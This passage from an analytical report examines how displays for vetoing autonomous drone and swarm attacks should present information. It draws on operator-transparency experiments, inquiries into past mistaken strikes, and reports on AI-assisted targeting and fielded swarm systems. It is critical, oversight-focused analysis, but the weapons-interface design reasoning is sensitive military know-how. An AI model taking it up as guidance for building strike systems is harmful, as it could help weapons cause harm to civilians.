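*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured performance instead. Thirty-one people used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots to a target and keep them away from hazards. In nearly 94% of tasks, more than half of the robots survived. But everyone used the same interface, so the study can't show whether another would have worked better or worse. The designers did not let users select single robots by tapping them, because it is hard to tap the right one when robots are close together. For the same reason, a veto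 button should be beside the announcement, not on a moving drone symbol.

Operators' preferences are an especially unreliable guide to choosing a veto display because operators seldom see the errors they miss. If a display makes 50 decisions feel easy and one of them is wrong, the operator remembers all 50 as easy. In the vehicle experiments, high transparency raised trust and usability ratings but did not change how often people rejected wrong advice. A force that chose its display by asking operators which they preferred would probably end up with one that reassures them.

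Operators' complaints are still worth collecting. Operators don't have to estimate how well they perform to report that text is too small, that two alerts sound alike or that the display leaves out a fact they need.

### Three ways to arrange the same facts

A designer who has settled on the facts still has to decide what the operator sees first.

| Design | What the operator sees first | Evidence |
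|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | The label, the reasons and the expected outcome | Tested on vehicle choices: people accepted more right advice but rejected no more wrong advice |
| Detail on demand | The label, with a button for the rest | Tested on vehicle choices: no gain in accuracy |
| Reason to stop first | The fact most likely to make the attack wrong | Only a proposal |

Detail on demand seems well suited to a short veto window, because operators spend time only on the cases that need it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested it in two experiments. In the first, 73 students previewed each mission for 6 seconds, chose low or high transparency, and then had up to 24 seconds to decide. In the second, another 88 students could open the extra detail at any time within 30 seconds.

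Participants asked for the extra detail in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared at once and caused little clutter. About a quarter of the second group never opened it. People were no more accurate when they had the choice than they were with either fixed display. Having the choice raised their workload in the first experiment, and in the second they trusted the software more than they did with low transparency.

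Students in the first experiment opened the detail more often for missions they had rated as difficult. This habit is sensible for vehicle choices but dangerous for attacks, because a wrong engagement can look easy. An operator who saw a clear picture of a truck in an open field would have no reason to press the button and learn that the location error was 24 metres. Students lost more of their bonus for mistakes on missions marked as high risk, but they opened the detail in 40% of those missions and 37% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

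The first layer of a layered display would therefore need to include every fact that could justify a veto. The second could hold details that help only afterwards or in training, such as the software version or the source of the map. Opening the second layer would take a press and a fresh look at the screen, perhaps 1 or 2 seconds.

The third design would replace the four lines of the invented display with something like "Military truck. Check: building 40 m, danger radius 33 m, occupancy unknown". At 12 words, it takes no longer to read than the original and gives the operator something specific to check. This may help because, in the experiment with "somewhat confident" advice, general doubt made students reject more advice, whether it was right or wrong. But no experiment described here has tested whether a specific doubt works better.

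The main danger is that the line names the wrong problem. An operator who is checking the building may overlook the red crescent on the truck. Suppose that an operator with a neutral display stops 50% of wrong attacks. With the new display, the operator stops 80% of those where the line names the real problem and 30% of those where it names something else. If p is the share of wrong attacks for which it names the real problem, the new display is better only when

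0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) > 0.5

which means that p must be above 40%. With 50 wrong attacks, a line that was right about 30 of them would lead the operator to stop 30 attacks instead of 25. A line that was right about only 10 would reduce the number to 20. These percentages are invented, but an experiment could measure all of them, provided that it planted some errors that the software knew about and some that it didn't.

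Designers would also have to decide when to show the line. If every announcement leads with a reason to stop and 95% of the attacks are sound, operators will learn that the reason usually doesn't justify a veto. If only some announcements include one, operators will treat its absence as an all-clear. A possible compromise is to state what nobody has checked when there is no reason to show, for example "No problem found. People inside building: not checked".

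If the software can tell that a reason is strong enough to justify a veto, the drone should wait for approval. Leading with the reason makes most sense for facts that software can detect but a person has to weigh, such as figures beside the truck who might be soldiers or children.

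## What displays showed in real strikes and fielded systems

Unlike researchers who plant wrong advice in an experiment, investigators of a real strike have to work out which advice was wrong, and they seldom try unless something has gone badly. The public record therefore contains several displays that failed and almost none that helped someone stop a bad attack, so it can't show how often either happens. Most well-documented cases also involve people approving attacks, or air defence, where the target is an aircraft or a missile. Armed forces rarely publish the screens, but inquiries describe which facts reached the people who could have stopped an attack, and sometimes in what form.

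### An altitude without a direction

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner, which was climbing, for an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

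The large screens in the ship's control room showed each aircraft as a symbol, without its altitude. To find the altitude, a crew member had to select the aircraft and read a number on a small display at their console. To tell whether it was climbing, they had to compare that number with an earlier one. The airliner climbed to about 13,500 feet in roughly seven minutes, so two readings five seconds apart would have differed by only about 160 feet. In the last minutes before the launch, crew members called out that the airliner was descending.

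Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty replayed the ship's recordings and found that the system had measured the aircraft climbing steadily throughout. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning that the aircraft was a possible threat.

The crew also believed that the aircraft had sent a military identification code, but the recordings show only a civilian code from the airliner. Investigators thought the operator had probably left the equipment set to receive signals from near the airport, where it picked up a different aircraft's code. A drone could similarly attribute a military vehicle's radio signal to the lorry parked beside it and announce an attack on the lorry.

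The investigation concluded that the ship's combat system had worked as designed, and it attributed the misreading to stress and "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit new information to an expected story. It also recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, since a system can work as designed and still present a vital fact badly. Expectation clearly mattered too, since the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which shared radar information with the cruiser, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

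An engagement announcement should show the direction of a change when the decision depends on it. "Climbing" takes about a quarter of a second to read, and nobody has to remember an earlier number. For a ground target, the display might show "moving away from troops" or "people getting out". Software can misjudge a movement, so the description would still need checking, but if a crew member shouted the opposite, everyone could see that it contradicted the display.

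### A wrong label and a minute to decide

Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

In the first case, the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft appeared to be heading for the battery. The crew interrogated it electronically and got no reply that identified it as friendly. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

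The crew could not see several facts that cast doubt on the label. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include an aircraft on a normal approach to its base. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the identification modes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't compare their own radar picture with the wider one. "No friendly reply" could therefore mean an enemy missile, a broken transponder or a missing code. Similarly, a no-strike check can report a pass because nobody has surveyed the area.

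The accident board found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms. It also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. That supports giving an operator a "hold" button, at least for targets such as a parked truck, which can't strike back and will usually still be there a minute later. Waiting is riskier with a real anti-radiation missile, which may kill the crew.

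In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described a largely automatic system that crews had learned to trust, and that was designed for heavy missile attacks but used in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. As a rough illustration, suppose that one object in 4,500 is a missile and that a "missile" label multiplies the odds by 19, as the calibrated score of 95% did for trucks. The odds that a labeled object is a missile are then still only about 1 to 240. This isn't an estimate of the real error rate, because the number of sorties is a poor measure of what any one battery saw, and the Tornado looked like a different kind of missile.

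The F/A-18 case comes closer to management by exception. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). A headquarters that controlled several batteries saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile and told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for a shot. The battery was in automatic mode, so the software fired once the launchers were ready.

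On this account, nobody at the headquarters intended to start the attack by giving the order, and no one had to decide anything further before it began. Better information about the track might have prevented the order, but so might a plain statement of what the order would do, such as "Automatic mode: launchers will fire when ready". An operator with a veto needs the same kind of statement. The word "attacking" doesn't make clear whether the drone is waiting for approval or will strike if the operator does nothing, and a force that switches between the two would have to show which one applies.

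### Eight hours of video

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US-based aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier a bomber had killed about 170 Afghans and 13 American service members outside the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and Ahmadi was driving one.

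Operators followed the car on live video for about eight hours, far longer than any veto window. They saw men load containers of water and mistook them for explosives. Over those hours, they had time to misread one ordinary event after another as preparation for an attack.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021. He found execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, but no violation of the law of war. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. He also found that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch. He told reporters that the child was easy to miss in real time and that a viewer had to be looking to notice.

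A person who could have stopped the strike could therefore have seen the child in the picture, so a sharper image or more time might not have been enough. The display would have had to draw someone's attention to the people nearby, or someone would have needed to have watching for them as their only job. Said recommended a "red team", people whose task is to challenge the assessment. He also wanted better information sharing among the people involved and a review of the procedures for checking whether civilians are present.

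CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned that civilians, possibly including children, were in the area, but only seconds before the missile hit. If that is right, the most important information reached the crew too late to use. An operator likewise can't use the last moments of a drone's veto window. In the earlier example, deciding, pressing the button and sending the veto took at least 1.2 seconds, so if the software detected a child one second before impact, the operator couldn't stop the strike and the drone would have to break off by itself.

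A field showing the target's history also calls for some caution. "Followed for 8 hours, matches intelligence report" would have accurately described Ahmadi's car, but it would also have made the attack look better founded. Adding "Identity: car type only, driver unknown" would have made the line safer by showing the weak point.

### The warning on the Minab records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a Revolutionary Guards base in Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

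The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that officials intended to delay publication until after the elections. The account below therefore relies on officials who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously.

The best-supported finding concerns outdated intelligence. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported in March that a preliminary military investigation held the United States responsible for the strike. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, which summarises the newspaper's account, says investigators believed that officers had produced the strike coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images show the school and the base as one compound in 2013,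 but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance.

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes a July CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of the sources said commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site, but the note was in a separate intelligence tool, not in the database that staff used to build the target list. Officials have neither confirmed nor denied this account.

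If that account is accurate, the display showed a relevant but general warning. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing the same CNN report, states that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old because analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. If many records carried the same flag, it gave commanders little help in choosing which targets to hold back, and they could only delay much of the opening attack or accept the risk across all of it. The analyst's note was specific to one site, so "Fence and separate entrance since 2016" would have given a reviewer a reason to stop this strike without stopping the others.

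Staff were under time pressure before the launch, while they were building the target lists. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies to coordinates chosen beforehand, so a last-second announcement built from the same record would probably have repeated the mistake. Extra reviewers might not have caught it either. TRT World notes that several agencies normally verify a target, but if they all rely on one old database entry, their agreement is no stronger as evidence than agreement among several drones running the same classifier. According to Egypt Independent, an official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

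The role of AI is much less certain. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, inside Palantir's Maven targeting software, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but this doesn't establish that it suggested the school. The Straits Times relays a later Bloomberg report that investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. This is a stronger claim because it concerns the inquiry itself, but until the Pentagon publishes the report, outsiders can't tell what the software did or what people relied on it for. It might have proposed the target, ranked a target that staff had already listed, or made an old entry look recently checked. Each possibility would call for a different change to the display.

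### Display, data and command

The five strikes had different mixtures of causes, and a better message to the operator would have addressed only some of them.

| Strike | Failure of display | Failure of data | Failure of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 1988 | Altitude on a small readout, with no sign of its direction | A military code attached to the wrong aircraft | The crew fitted what they saw to an expected attack |
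| Tornado, 2003 | A missile label, without the reasons to doubt it | Broad classification criteria and unreliable identification signals | The Army deployed the battery without its communications equipment |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Perhaps no clear sign that "ready" meant "fire" | A false missile track | An order to prepare went to a battery in automatic mode |
| Car in Kabul, 2021 | A child visible but easy to miss | Intelligence that matched the wrong car | Confirmation bias and poor communication |
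| School in Minab, 2026 | Reportedly a general warning, without the analyst's note | A database entry about ten years out of date | Commanders reportedly went ahead despite the warning |

The 1988 case is the clearest failure of display, because the system had the correct altitude but didn't show it in a form the crew could use. In Minab, if the target record didn't contain the fence, rearranging the record could not have shown it, although a link between the two systems could have. In Kabul, the important fact was visible in the picture, but the people watching needed a reason to look for it.

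How an inquiry divides blame also tends to depend on its remit. An investigation into a crew's conduct will naturally find errors by the crew. The cruiser investigation found that the combat system worked as designed, which would support more training, but it also made a recommendation about altitude that would support a new screen. Someone designing an announcement has to look beyond the main cause an inquiry reports and ask what each person could see at the time.

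### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known figure for how long people spend reviewing a machine's targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, and the sources said the check often amounted to confirming that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

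The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Later reporting has also disputed the first version. The 20-second figure is therefore a claim about how some officers worked, and it may not describe the army's procedure or even the practice of most units. The Cipher Brief treats the "rubber-stamping" of machine recommendations in Gaza as established, but the conflicting accounts don't establish it.

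If the officers' description is right, the short review was only part of the problem. Confirming that a target is male can expose some mistakes, such as a woman using a phone that belonged to a militant, but it can't reveal that a man was wrongly identified as a militant, even if the check takes 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds. The officers were also approving attacks, so an unfinished review should have left the target alone. Under management by exception, the attack would go ahead unless someone vetoed it.

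A less disputed example of the volume involved is Ukraine's Avengers software, which analyses video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide where to use ammunition. At 12,000 a week, one person working without a break would have about 50 seconds for each asset, and spending five minutes on each would require six people on duty at all times. The figure is a maximum, and staff presumably don't consider attacking every asset, so the real load could be much lighter. The same calculation can be used to test a claim of human review, by comparing the staff time available per target with the time a check takes.

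Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, spoke to members of the US Congress on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes her as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether someone supervising several AI-enabled systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. She also said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

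She testified before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members that holds hearings on human rights. The commission's official hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists the other witnesses, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and a university ethics centre. Her testimony is expert argument and does not measure how often operators miss errors, but the experiments support her point that there is a problem of evidence.

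A veto makes that problem worse. Pressing an approval button at least records that a person acted, even if they never looked at the picture. When a drone attacks because nobody objected, the log is the same whether the operator studied the announcement carefully or had left the room. A force could record whether the announcement was on the screen and where the operator was looking, but neither would show that the operator could recognise a wrong attack. The operator's veto rates in a test with planted errors would be better evidence.

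### What swarm interfaces show

Published descriptions of swarm interfaces concentrate on how a person gives orders. The OFFSET programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let small units direct up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. In one team's version, a commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a three-dimensional model of the area with symbols for the robots. The commander chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and the software assigned robots to it.

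Julie Adams and colleagues measured that commander's workload in the programme's final exercise and described the results in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. This is evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but it doesn't show that the same person could judge an individual attack while overloaded, which would be the harder test for a veto.

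In the publicly described Ukrainian systems, a person usually picks the target. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, describes three examples. With Pasika, drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until the operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. With Swarmer's software, one operator uses a scout drone to find a target, and two bombers then attack it automatically. Nemyx, from the American company Auterion, lets an operator select targets, which the drones then attack in order of priority. Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of its drone kits, but the article says only that Nemyx may already be in use there.

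In other systems, the person decides earlier. Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator software controls mixed groups of drones and ground vehicles. In company footage described by NextGen Defense, a person gives the order, the system confirms it, and the drones then search for the target and strike it. In a Swedish test in January 2026, a single drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a pilot stood by and stayed connected throughout but did not intervene.

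| System | What the person decides | What the software then does |
|---|---|---|
| OFFSET | The tactic and where to use it | Assigns and moves the vehicles |
| Pasika | The target, while the drones circle | Carries out the strike on instruction |
| Swarmer | The target, using a scout drone | Sends the bombers to attack |
| Nemyx | The targets | Divides them among the drones and attacks |
| Fury Orchestrator | The mission order | Finds the target and attacks |
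| Swedish test drone | The mission and its limits | Ranks, selects and attacks a target |

None of these public descriptions includes a pending attack shown with a countdown and a veto button, or lists the information that would appear with it. The Swedish test comes nearest, because the pilot could apparently have taken over. But the account omits what the pilot saw, whether the drone announced its choice and how long the pilot had. The drone attacked the right kind of vehicle on a test range, so the pilot's inaction doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong choice.

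Some systems may have no operator watching a display. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

The Ukrainian arrangements avoid part of the veto problem because the operator has looked at the target before the attack begins, but they don't cover what happens afterwards. If a bus stops beside the target while the drones are on their way, the operator needs a way to find out and call them off. An announcement showing only what has changed since the approval would suit this case well.

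In these swarms, a veto also has to apply to the target and reach every drone that could take it over. Under Nemyx, if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. If the operator vetoes drone 7's attack on a truck and the software treats drone 7 as no longer available, drone 8 might attack the same truck. The display should therefore confirm that the veto covers every drone, with something like "Truck removed for all drones".

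Drones can also change places by accident. The Straits Times reports that Russia's V2U drones have wings of different colours to mark their order of attack. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead risks attacking out of turn and leading the drones behind it to do the same. An announcement such as "Drone 7 attacking truck" could then become false during the veto window, and the operator would be studying the wrong target. The announcement would need to update at once, and the countdown should restart if the target had changed.

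The Pentagon is developing its own software for controlling swarms, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced the competition in January, offering up to $100 million for software that turns spoken, written or touch commands into tasks for many vehicles. In it, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". His requirement covers the first two levels of transparency but not the third, which would include the harm an attack might do to people nearby.

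The department announced in November 2026 that the effort was moving forward. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes software that would put one operator in charge of mixed fleets, with a single way to assign tasks, supervise the vehicles and keep track of what they are doing. Neither account describes a veto display. Evaluators are testing entries live and considering whether each one reduces the operator's workload and works with different vehicles. The department plans to publish the results when the competition ends. In the vehicle experiments, lower workload did not come with better rejection of wrong advice, so a competition that measured only workload and compatibility could select an interface that made wrong attacks easier to overlook.
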